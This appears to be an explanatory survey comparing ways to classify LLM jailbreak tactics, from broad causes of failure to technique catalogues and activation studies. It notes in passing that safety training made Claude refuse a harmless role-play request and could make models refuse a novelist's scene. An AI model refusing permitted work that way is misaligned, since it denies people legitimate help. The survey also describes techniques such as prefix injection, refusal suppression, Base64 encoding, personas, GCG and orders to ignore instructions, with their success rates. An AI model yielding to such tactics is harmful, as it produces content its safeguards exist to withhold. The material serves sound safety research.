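# How finely to divide jailbreak tactics: mechanisms, techniques, mined clusters and learned primitives

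## What is a jailbreak tactic, and what does it mean to divide tactics finely?

A large language model produces text in reply to a prompt, and chatbot developers train their models to refuse some prompts, such as requests for help with violence or weapons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out what the system would normally refuse to provide. Early jailbreaks were texts that users found and shared online, including one called "Do Anything Now". Researchers later wrote programs that alter such texts or search for new ones, and *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods of both kinds.

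A jailbreak tactic is an identifiable way of changing a request so that the model is less likely to refuse it. Examples include telling a story, giving the model a character to play and misspelling a word. A prompt can combine several tactics, and different jailbreaks can share them. Researchers have sorted tactics into as few as two general causes of failure and as many as several thousand clusters mined from chat logs. These schemes are hard to compare because a single entry in one can correspond to hundreds in another.

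### Hazard and attack

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) separates what a prompt asks for, the hazard, from how it asks, the attack. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy. An attack is the strategy that induces the harmful output, such as an encoding or a persona. The two can vary independently, so the relationship between them is many-to-many.

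The MLCommons benchmark depends on this separation. MLCommons sent eight models 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and then sent the requests again after applying known attacks. With the attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The share also varied by attack. It was highest for role-play and template prompts, at 35.7%, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct orders to drop the rules and small changes of wording. The attack figures cannot be worked out from the hazard figures, or the reverse.

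### A running example

Suppose a user wants something the model should refuse and doesn't ask for it outright. In the prompt, the user presents the request as a scene in a story and has the model play a character who would know the answer and have no qualms about giving it. The user also disguises one word that might give the request away and dictates the answer's opening words.

The hazard could be any of the eleven. The attack combines four tactics: a fictional frame, a persona, a disguised word and a dictated opening. Such combinations are common enough to study in their own right. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which mined tactics from users' conversations with chatbots, charts which tactics occur together.

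### What can count as one item

A catalogue could record this prompt under any of six kinds of unit.

| Unit | What counts as one item | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | A reason, in the model or its training, why a tactic works | Safety training that included too few disguised words |
| Family | A broad group of tactics that work alike | Pretence, which takes in both the story and the persona |
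| Technique | A named way of changing a request | Assigning a persona |
| Variant | One version of a technique | A persona with a professional reason to answer |
| Exact prompt | One text, word for word | The whole prompt as sent |
| Attack algorithm | A procedure that produces prompts | A program that rewrites the story until the model complies |

The four units from family to exact prompt run from broadest to narrowest. A cause of failure does not quite fit this order, since one tactic may work for two reasons at once. An attack algorithm is a different kind of thing, because it is a way of producing prompts. A program or a patient user could have written the running example, and the model would receive the same text.

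*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) records an algorithm and the text it produces as separate items. For example, it has one entry for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that uses a model's internal gradients to find a string of characters that makes refusal less likely when added to a request, and another entry for the string. Chu and colleagues classify whole methods, sorting 17 of them into six categories by whether the method changes the question and, if so, how it produces the changed prompt. One of these methods, Combination, joins an encoding to a dictated opening and a dictated style. Chu and colleagues count it once, under obfuscation, although a catalogue of techniques would list three techniques.

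The word "mechanism" can blur the difference between how a prompt is produced and what it does to the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines each of its seven types by a distinct mechanism, yet one type is defined by how the prompts are produced: another language model writes or refines them. Maple and Tapwal's team use "mechanism" for what a prompt does to the model, and classify prompts by features a reader can observe in them. From here on, "mechanism" means a visible change to the prompt.

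### Three separate choices

Whoever designs a scheme has to settle how finely it divides, by what criterion, and how many labels one prompt may carry.

Granularity, or how finely something is divided, can vary widely for the same material. Iyer and colleagues extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers on jailbreaks and related attacks, such as those that leak data or run up computing costs. After merging aliases and duplicates, they had 2,521 attack groups. They sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 lowest-level categories, called leaves, and assigned each leaf to one cell of a 24-cell grid. The number of attacks in the papers could be given as the number of mentions, groups, leaves or cells.

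Two schemes of equal size can still divide by different criteria. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reviews several earlier schemes: one grouped 448 handcrafted prompts by style, another used 13 scenarios that usage policies forbid, and a third sorted attacks by how they are generated. Its own scheme assigns harmful prompts to classes of cyber-attack, such as phishing or privilege escalation, on the ground that earlier work neglected the intent behind a prompt. In the terms above, this is closer to a classification of hazards. It would help someone who wants to know what attackers are trying to achieve, but it would give the same label to a phishing request told as a story and the same request written in code. If a scheme mixes criteria, with one branch divided by format and another by intent, a new prompt may fit both.

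The running example could be labelled as fiction, labelled as a hybrid, or left out, depending on how many labels a scheme allows and how it handles combined tactics. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, one of which covers both fictional scenarios and impersonation, while another covers encoding and obfuscation. If the scheme allows several labels, the example gets at least these two, and its story and persona share one label. If it allows only one, somebody has to decide which tactic matters most. *SoK* assigns an attack that spans categories to its dominant mechanism. The MLCommons taxonomy does the same for single prompts and leaves out those in which nothing clearly dominates. *JailBound* (2026) has a category for compositional or hybrid attacks, which would include the example, but that label doesn't identify the tactics it combines.

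### Partitions and refinements

Mathematics has an exact word for a division with no overlaps and no leftovers. A partition of a set is a division into non-empty groups such that every member belongs to exactly one group. Take four tactics (a story frame, a screenplay frame, an assigned persona and a misspelled word) and three ways of dividing them:

- P: {story, screenplay, persona}, {misspelling}
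- Q: {story, screenplay}, {persona}, {misspelling}
- R: {story, persona}, {screenplay, misspelling}

Q is a refinement of P, because every group in Q lies wholly inside one group of P. A fixed rule can therefore convert Q labels to P labels. Converting P labels to Q labels means examining the tactics again, since P does not distinguish a persona from a story. R instead groups tactics by whether they change how the text looks on the page. It is neither finer nor coarser than P, and no rule converts the labels of one into those of the other.

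A longer list of categories is therefore not always a finer one. Iyer and colleagues sort their 507 leaves into six categories, by how the literature treats an attack, and also into the 24 cells, by the attacker's target and the defence that the attack gets round. The cells do not subdivide the categories. GCG, for example, belongs to the category of methods for generating attacks, which has 77 leaves, and to the cell for obfuscation aimed at safety training, which has 125, so that cell must contain leaves from other categories.

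Catalogues used in practice also depart from the strict definition of a partition, which allows no empty groups. Of the 507 leaves, 106 contain no attack from the papers; the team added them because such attacks appear in the wider security literature or seemed possible. Partitioning tactics also does not by itself partition prompts. The prompt in the running example belongs to several groups even when each of its four tactics belongs to exactly one.

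### Comparing descriptions by calculation

Five thousand tactic descriptions make about 12.5 million pairs, too many for people to compare by reading. The usual substitute is to compare sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *WildTeaming at Scale* maps its tactics using an embedding of each tactic's description.

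Cosine similarity compares two such lists by the angle between them, treating each as an arrow from the origin. For lists u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from −1 to 1. For u = (2, 1, 0) and v = (4, 2, 0) it is 10 / (√5 × √20) = 1, since the arrows point the same way and their lengths do not matter. For u and w = (0, 1, 2) it is 1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2.

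A designer can set a similarity threshold above which two descriptions count as the same tactic, and a higher threshold generally leaves more and smaller groups. But a threshold alone does not determine the groups. Suppose three descriptions point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, so that neighbours have a similarity of 0.87 and the outer two have 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. A clustering algorithm needs another rule to decide whether these are one tactic or two. Similarity is also measured only between descriptions, so two tactics with similar descriptions may still work on different models.

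### Attack success rate

The standard measure of a jailbreak's effect is the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge counts as successful.

An attack's success rate depends on the model it is used against. In Chu and colleagues' tests, a widely shared template called AIM succeeded on 99% of forbidden questions with the model Vicuna and on none with Llama 3. With no jailbreak, Llama 3 gave answers that counted as successes to 39% of the same questions. Comparing the template's rate with this baseline shows that the template made Llama 3 more cautious.

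The judge matters as much. Maple and Yucel's team point out that studies have no standard definition of success. Some require only that the model does not explicitly refuse, others require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. The team's own automated judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe, which makes small differences between tactics hard to trust. Granularity also matters because many attacks have adjustable settings, and a published rate may describe only one of them. For the benchmark, the team picked the settings that scored highest in trials, so its figure for role-play reflects strong versions and could be quite different for the average role-play prompt.

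### What depends on the choice

Consistent labelling becomes harder as categories become narrower, because labellers can agree on a coarse category but choose different fine categories within it. When Iyer and colleagues had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks, it matched the first on 94.5% of them at the level of four broad targets and on 80.5% at the level of the 24 cells. Their human check found 86.1% agreement on cells and a kappa of 0.70 on leaves, but these two figures aren't directly comparable because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance.

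A search grows quickly with the number of tactics. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a public dataset that stores over 50,000 harmful queries and over 13,000 tactics separately, so that an attacking program can combine them at random. Pairing one query with one tactic gives more than 650 million combinations. There are about 84 million ways to choose two tactics from the dataset, compared with 190 ways to choose two techniques from a catalogue of twenty.

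Coverage, the share of a scheme's categories that a set of attacks has tested, also depends on the unit counted. Iyer and colleagues found that three well-known benchmarks together reach at most 25% of the cells in their scheme, but about 80% if each cell is weighted by its number of leaves. They prefer the lower figure because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have written about an area, not how dangerous it is.

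Developers of defences face the same choice when they decide what to train on. An attack that Chu and colleagues call LAA succeeded every time against DeepSeek-V3, but PromptGuard alone cut its success rate to zero. They attribute this weakness to how similar the prompts are, since they are generated from a few starting templates. Two methods with more varied prompts still succeeded more than 15% of the time against all eight defences together. Training on exact prompts may therefore stop little besides those prompts. Training on a whole family of attacks risks teaching the model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including a novelist's harmless scene. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Refusals of this kind are one of several possible explanations, and the results don't show which is correct.

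## Can a few causes of failure account for all jailbreaks?

The coarsest schemes sort jailbreaks by why they work. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, both arising from how developers train chatbots, and several later schemes build on them. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large and varied collection. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and, with a much smaller set of examples, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak may succeed because the rest of the training outweighs the refusal training, or because the refusal training never covered that kind of prompt.

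### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where refusing would conflict with something else the model learned to do. Their main example is what they call prefix injection, in which the prompt tells the model to begin its response with a harmless-looking opening. They suggest that the model writes the opening because its training penalized refusals of harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so pretraining then makes the model more likely to continue with an answer.

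Refusal suppression, another attack built on this cause, instructs the model not to use words that are common in refusals. Following this instruction makes the model less likely to start with the usual first words of a refusal. Once it has begun to answer, its pretraining makes it more likely to finish the answer than to switch abruptly to a refusal.

In mismatched generalization, the model can understand an input but its safety training does not extend to it. The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues think it likely that large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining and that safety training contains no requests written in it. They place other disguises under this cause, such as swapping letters for similar-looking symbols. They also include undisguised prompts, such as one that mixes the request in with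 unrelated ones or asks for the answer in an unusual format.

Both parts of the definition are necessary, because a model that cannot read an encoding cannot answer the request, and if a model reads the encoding but still refuses, its safety training has generalized.

### The tests of 2023

Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on each cause and tested 30 methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main prompt set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from a published set of adversarial tests. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and counted an on-topic answer as a success even if it was inaccurate.

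| Change to the request | Cause behind the design | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 for request and answer | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Unrelated requests around the real one | Mismatched generalization | 44% | 47% |
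| Dictated opening, refusal suppression and Base64 | Both | 56% | 66% |
| The same three with a restriction on style | Both | 69% | 84% |
| The same four with a website format and other formatting limits | Both | 94% | 81% |

For each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded on each model. The team then ran the three strongest methods on 317 more requests, generated by GPT-4, that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. Nobody on the team looked at these requests until the data had been collected. The longest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. All these figures describe models released in the spring of 2023 and are out of date, but they are still useful as a test of the two causes.

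Wei and colleagues altered two attacks to check that the details of an attack mattered. On GPT-4, replacing the dictated opening with a neutral greeting cut the attack's success rate from 22% to 6%, and reversing the rules of refusal suppression cut its success rate from 25% to zero. So the extra text alone does not explain the effect, as the account based on competing objectives predicts. However, the numbers are small (22% of 32 requests is seven), and the dictated opening failed on Claude in both versions. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies kept the models and their training private.

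A combined attack can succeed on requests where each of its parts fails alone. On Claude, the dictated opening, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded separately on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests. Even if no two of them succeeded on the same request, together they would cover only 54%, but the prompt that combined them succeeded on 66%.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model may withstand each of several techniques separately and still fail against them together, because its safety training does not generalize to the combination. On this view, combining techniques is itself a form of mismatched generalization, even when some of them rely on competing objectives.

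### What a mixed class does to the scheme

If the strongest attacks draw on both causes, a scheme with one class per cause has no good place for them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) uses four classes: Wei's two causes, a third called adversarial robustness, and mixed attacks. The 2026 version in the journal *Neurocomputing* keeps all four.

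They derive the three causes by comparing the texts in pretraining with the smaller set of examples that developers use to teach helpfulness and refusal. Competing objectives arise where an answer would be both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization arises where pretraining covers kinds of text that the smaller set leaves out. Adversarial robustness fails where the smaller set covers harmful requests too thinly, so a slight change to the text is enough to avoid a refusal.

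The third cause covers attacks such as GCG, which searches for a string to append to a request. But this cause is hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization. The distinction depends on whether safety training had no examples of a given kind or too few, which nobody without access to the training data can check.

Peláez-González and colleagues list ten mixed attacks on text models. Three causes can combine in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways if at least one is present: three involve a single cause and four involve several. The ten attacks cover all four mixtures:

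- Three combine competing objectives with adversarial robustness.
- Three combine mismatched generalization with adversarial robustness.
- Two combine competing objectives with mismatched generalization.
- Two use all three causes.

An engineer who knows only that an attack is "mixed" can't tell whether to collect more safety examples, change the training objective or do both. But the list records the causes for each attack, so engineers lose that information only if they use the class label alone.

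One of the ten entries is *Jailbroken* itself. The entry covers the whole paper, although many of the attacks Wei and colleagues tested exploit only one cause of failure. The size of a mixed class therefore depends partly on whether the classifier sorts tactics, prompts or papers.

Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026), in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, avoid a mixed class by allowing several labels. Their survey covers 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers. The top tier of their scheme separates weaknesses that arise in training from those that arise while the model generates text, and the middle tier has four types:

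- **Out-of-distribution** attacks use languages, encodings or formats that are rare in training data. This type is close to mismatched generalization.
- **Implicit pattern** attacks use common patterns of human behaviour that the model learned from its data, such as playing a role or yielding to persuasion.
- **Attention dilution** attacks surround the harmful request with other material, so that it receives a smaller share of the model's processing.
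- **Prefix dependency** attacks use the fact that a model produces each word from the words before it and does not go back to reassess them.

The lowest tier divides these types into nine methods of exploitation. It splits prefix dependency by how much access the attacker has to the model, and implicit pattern by whether the attacker searches for a suitable pattern or learns one from earlier successes. These categories describe the attacker's resources and procedure, so they no longer divide attacks by cause.

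All three members of the team labelled every method separately and then settled their disagreements. They assigned more than one of the four types to 31 of the 43 methods, and all four types to two of them. A single class for mixed methods would have contained nearly three quarters of the survey. Allowing several labels keeps the detail, but some labels do little to distinguish the methods, since 34 of the 43 count as implicit pattern.

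The causes may still be right despite this overlap, because published attacks often bundle several tactics, and each tactic may have one main cause. But the overlap does mean that causes work better as tags for individual tactics than as separate categories for whole attacks.

### Can a cause be read off a prompt?

Tagging tactics by cause is difficult because different teams often assign different causes to the same tactic. For example, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) applies Wei's two causes to GCG and attributes it to mismatched generalization, while the other two schemes classify it differently.

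| Tactic | Wei and colleagues' causes | Peláez-González and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | Competing objectives | Competing objectives | Implicit pattern |
| Disguised word | Mismatched generalization | Mismatched generalization for an encoding, adversarial robustness for a typing error | Out-of-distribution |
| Forced opening | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization | Prefix dependency |
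| GCG string | Mismatched generalization, according to Ball and colleagues | Adversarial robustness | Implicit pattern and prefix dependency |

The schemes roughly agree about encodings. They disagree about forced openings, partly because the attacks differ slightly. In Wei's example the attacker asks the model for the opening, whereas in Peláez-González's basic example the attacker writes it directly into the model's output. The schemes also disagree about GCG, which is harder to explain because all the teams mean the same attack. The implicit pattern label is especially odd for GCG, because Zhou and colleagues define that type by human behaviour but describe GCG's strings as nonsensical.

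Examining the prompt alone cannot settle such disputes, because the cause of a failure depends on both the prompt and how the particular model was trained. For example, the same Base64 request can exploit a gap between abilities and safety training in one model but not in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand such requests, so it had no gap to exploit. GPT-4 could, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests in that form. If a developer adds enough Base64 examples to the safety training of a later model, the gap closes again.

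More than one cause can also explain the same successful jailbreak. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) studies attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and attributes their success to both of Wei's causes. Helpfulness competes with safety because the model follows the user's instructions from turn to turn, and there is a mismatch because safety training contains few conversations of this kind. Either cause would be enough to explain the success, and the conversation doesn't show how much each contributes.

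Zhou and colleagues have the most formal definitions but run into the same limit. They describe attention dilution, for example, with two ratios. One compares the length of the altered prompt with the length of the original request, which anyone can calculate from the text. The other compares the model's attention to distracting material with its attention to the harmful part, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. Many attacks raise both ratios, which they say makes it difficult to judge either effect in isolation. They also concede that no principled method exists for dividing an attack's success among the weaknesses it exploits.

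The running example would count as mixed under Peláez-González's scheme and could plausibly receive all four of Zhou's types: out-of-distribution for the disguised word, implicit pattern for the persona, attention dilution for the story and prefix dependency for the opening. An observer can identify the four tactics from the text, but whether any of them made a difference depends on the model.

### Do the causes match differences inside models?

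Researchers can look for evidence inside models whose internal values they can inspect. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A direction in activation space is a pattern of change in those numbers, written as a vector. If the proposed causes correspond to separate internal processes, attacks should change the activations in similar directions when they share a cause and in different directions when they don't.

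Ball and colleagues collected 25 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei's study, and 352 harmful requests. They used four open models: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well on a model, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, in a middle layer, with and without the jailbreak. The average difference over n requests gave a vector for that type:

v = (1/n) Σ (a_jailbreak − a_plain).

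They then took 20 successful examples of each type and reran them, subtracting one type's vector from the activations at every token. The average success rate across all types fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and on which type had supplied the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The GCG vector cut success to zero on all three models for which they built one, even though most of the other jailbreaks, unlike GCG, were readable text. Subtracting a vector from a type with one of Wei's two causes also reduced the success of types with the other cause.

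The vectors also worked in the other direction. Adding them to plain harmful requests made Vicuna 13B answer between 34% and 83% of the requests, compared with 3% for a random vector. The vectors therefore affect whether the model refuses, rather than only reflecting unusual wording.

Ball and colleagues infer that the jailbreaks share a component, but it need not be a shared cause. The model refuses most of the plain requests and answers many of the jailbroken ones, so the difference between the two sets of activations will include whatever separates refusing from answering. Ball and colleagues cite evidence that a single direction controls refusal in language models. A persona and a Base64 request could stop the model from refusing in different ways and still produce overlapping vectors.

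The team looked for one possible mechanism by measuring how strongly the activations represented a request as harmful. Most successful jailbreaks weakened this signal, but the size of the drop did not correspond to how often they succeeded. Jailbreaks that asked for poems caused some of the largest drops but were among the less successful types. On Qwen, a persona jailbreak with a 97% success rate had a smaller effect on the signal.

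The result doesn't distinguish between Wei's causes either. Ball and colleagues note that when a model detects harm but still answers, the instruction-following objective may have outweighed the safety objective, or the safety training may have failed to connect this kind of harmful input to a refusal. A further experiment on a helpfulness direction was inconclusive.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a different design. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

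When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model that the team describes as lacking explicit safety training. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features, and they challenge studies that assume universal features, including Ball's.

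The stronger statements on each side do conflict, since features cannot be both shared and entirely non-overlapping. The measurements are easier to reconcile. Suppose that the vector for each type of jailbreak is the sum of a part s that all types share and a part d that belongs to that type alone, and that all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between two types is then

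(s · s) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2,

because only the shared parts contribute to the top line. Most of the similarities that Ball and colleagues measured were between 0.4 and 0.6. In such a model, subtracting one type's vector would remove the shared part from every other type and could restore refusal. A probe that had learned to rely on the type-specific parts would still fail on a new attack.

This is only an illustration, and it doesn't explain the probe results. If the shared part decides whether a jailbreak succeeds, a probe should find it and work on new attacks. The probes may have missed it because they used an average over all layers, whereas Ball and colleagues took their vectors from a middle layer. They may also have learned a shortcut. Some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a probe can score well by recognizing which attack a prompt uses, which doesn't help with attacks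 missing from its training data. The data were also limited in places, with the best attack on Llama 3.2 succeeding on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300.

Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes cannot detect. Their own steering experiment gives some reason to think so. They trained the probes on jailbreak prompts, but when they used the probes to alter models' activations on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, they could still raise or lower the rate of harmful answers.

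Neither study directly tests whether Wei's two causes are the right division. That would require comparing transfer within a cause with transfer between causes. Kirch and colleagues left out one attack at a time, never all the attacks attributed to one cause. Ball's subtraction worked so well for nearly every type that such a difference would be hard to detect.

The closest evidence is Ball and colleagues' map of the activation changes, in which prompts of the same type formed clear clusters. On the Vicuna models, similar types also lay near each other, with style restrictions in one area, evil personas in another and fictional or distracting tasks in a third. This grouping was weaker on Qwen and MPT. Wei and colleagues attribute both style restrictions and personas to competing objectives, so the grouping is finer than their two causes and closer to the families and techniques of an ordinary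 catalogue.

All this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The largest commercial models, and models that reason at length before they answer, may behave differently. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of models that companies keep private.

### What broad causes are good for

The best argument for broad causes is that they help researchers find attacks that nobody has tried, whereas a catalogue of techniques records what has worked. Mismatched generalization implies that a new ability can create a new weakness, and the 2023 tests support this. The ability to read Base64 exposed GPT-4 to an attack that had succeeded on only 3% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues applied the same reasoning to ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. GPT-4 could not reliably follow it, but they suggested that a successor might be able to, and so become vulnerable.

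Peláez-González and colleagues extend the argument to images. Developers can collect millions of images for pretraining, but people have to produce the safety examples, so a model trained on images is likely to gain abilities faster than safeguards. Attackers have succeeded by putting the text of a request into a picture. The scheme also helps identify gaps in the known attacks. Peláez-González and colleagues knew of no attack that used images to set competing objectives against each other, and proposed studying the possibility.

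These predictions are loose, however. Mismatched generalization covers unusual input such as text with letters replaced by similar-looking symbols, yet GPT-4 refused 84% of such requests and Claude refused all of them. The theory can fit this result by supposing that safety training covered that disguise, just as it can fit the failure of ROT13 by supposing that the models could not read it. It could not have predicted which encodings the models would be able to read but safety training would not cover.

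Different causes also suggest different remedies. More safety data in more languages and formats should narrow a mismatch, but would do less about competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues trace to the training objective itself. They suggest that developers may need to build human values into pretraining instead of adding refusals afterwards. They also argue that any filter must be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter that cannot read Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it. Peláez-González and colleagues recommend withholding the programming functions that let attackers write the opening of an answer directly into the output. Zhou and colleagues suggest checks during and after generation for prefix dependency, and splitting the input into segments for attention dilution.

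Training Claude v1.3 against one family of tactics blocked that family but left others open, which shows why a developer might want a remedy aimed at a cause. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The persona template AIM, which succeeded on 75% of the 32 harmful requests with GPT-4, failed on all of them with Claude, but combinations of tactics that used no persona succeeded on up to 84%. The training also affected legitimate users, because Claude refused a harmless request when it came in a role-play prompt.

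It is still a conjecture that a remedy aimed at a cause would do better. A fair test would be to train a model on some of the attacks attributed to mismatched generalization and measure whether the rest of them weaken more than attacks attributed to competing objectives. None of the three taxonomies reports such an experiment.

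## How do expert catalogues decide what counts as one technique?

It is hard to tell from a prompt why a model failed, so most experts who catalogue jailbreaks classify what the attacker does instead. They started from very different material. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted prompts from a website. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) began with the levels at which linguists describe language. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) combined a literature review with the entries to a competition. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) drew on interviews with people who attack models, and *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used social science research on persuasion. The seven families in *Guarding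 the Guardrails* merge several of these schemes.

| Catalogue | What it divides | Criterion | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78 prompts from one website | How the prompt changes the conversation | 3 types, 10 patterns |
| Rao and colleagues | Malicious text sent to a model | The level of language it exploits | 5 levels, with 3 intents kept separate |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Attacks from earlier papers and a competition | The parts an attack contains | 29 techniques |
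| Inie and colleagues | Practices described in 28 interviews | What attackers do and what they call it | 5 categories, 12 strategies, 35 techniques |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Published techniques and attacks by 48 students | How the prompt gets past safeguards | 7 families, 31 subtypes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Ways of persuading people | The kind of social influence | 13 strategies, 40 techniques |

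Zeng's catalogue has the narrowest subject, since all 40 of its techniques are forms of persuasion, yet it has the largest number in the last column.

### Patterns of prompts and levels of language

Three members of Liu's team sorted the 78 prompts separately, starting from eight patterns in an existing guide. They compared results, merged some categories, added others and sorted the prompts again until they agreed. The final ten patterns include character role play, translation and program execution. A prompt can fit more than one pattern.

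Liu and colleagues then grouped the patterns into three types. A pretending prompt changes the context, for example by turning the conversation into a game, but still asks the forbidden question. An attention-shifting prompt changes both the context and the apparent task, so that the model continues or translates a text instead of answering a question. A privilege-escalation prompt is meant to make the model drop its restrictions altogether, for example by invoking a special mode.

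These categories were very uneven. Pretending occurred in 97% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%. The patterns were just as uneven. Liu's team ran each prompt 25 times per forbidden scenario on each model, so the 1,750 attempts per scenario listed for character role play correspond to 70 prompts, and the 25 listed for translation correspond to one. By the same arithmetic, seven of the ten patterns occurred in three prompts or fewer.

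The scheme gave Liu and colleagues an early picture of the jailbreak prompts users were sharing, which overwhelmingly used pretence. It is much less useful for comparing patterns. Simulated jailbreaking had the highest success rate, at 93.5%, and program execution the lowest, at 69.0%, but each rate seems to be based on two prompts. Both rates also include two scenarios in which ChatGPT answered every time, even without a jailbreak.

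Rao and colleagues objected that lists of observed attacks were ad hoc and lacked a theory. They proposed five levels:

- Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding.
- Lexical techniques depend on particular words or strings.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques use the structure of a sequence of words, such as an unfinished sentence that the model will complete.
- Semantic techniques depend mainly on literal meaning, such as a direct order to ignore earlier instructions.
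- Pragmatic techniques depend on meaning in context, which includes role-play and persuasion.

The running example from the first section would get three of these labels. Its disguised word is orthographic, and its story and persona are both pragmatic. Its dictated opening is morpho-syntactic, because Rao's team classifies Wei and colleagues' prefix injection that way.

Rao and colleagues believe that the five levels cover every attack by someone who cannot access the model's parameters, but they make no such claim for their subtypes, which reflect only the attacks seen so far. The claim about the levels is plausible, but mostly because the levels are so broad. Any text must work through its characters, words, structure or meaning. Assigning attacks to levels also requires judgement. Nearly every attack relies on the model understanding something, so the team calls an attack semantic only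 if meaning plays the most important part. When they reclassified Wei's attacks, they put requests for poems under both the orthographic and the pragmatic level.

Recording the attacker's intent separately brought them a clearer benefit. The three intents are to leak information, to produce harmful or otherwise misaligned content, and to make the system worse at its task. Annotators checked 800 outputs from four models for whether the model departed from its assigned task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. OPT departed from its task in 58% of cases and gave the attacker the intended result in 11%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%. OPT was therefore easier to derail but less likely to do what the attacker wanted, a difference that a list mixing techniques with aims can easily obscure.

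### Techniques made of other techniques

Schulhoff and colleagues ran a 2023 competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Contestants had to make a model ignore an application's instructions and either output a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. This is prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking but involves overriding the application developer's instructions and doesn't require a harmful request.

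To build the catalogue, Schulhoff's team listed the techniques in earlier papers, merged those with similar definitions and added new ones from the competition. Two earlier papers had used "direct instruction attack" and "direct injection attack" for different things, so the team replaced these names with "context continuation" and "context ignoring".

They then linked the entries by two relations, "is a kind of" and "is a part of". For example, typos are a kind of obfuscation, and an attack that tells the model to ignore its instructions and do something else is a kind of compound instruction, because it gives at least two orders. Under the second relation, a special case attack usually has two parts, a simple instruction and a claim that some special case applies.

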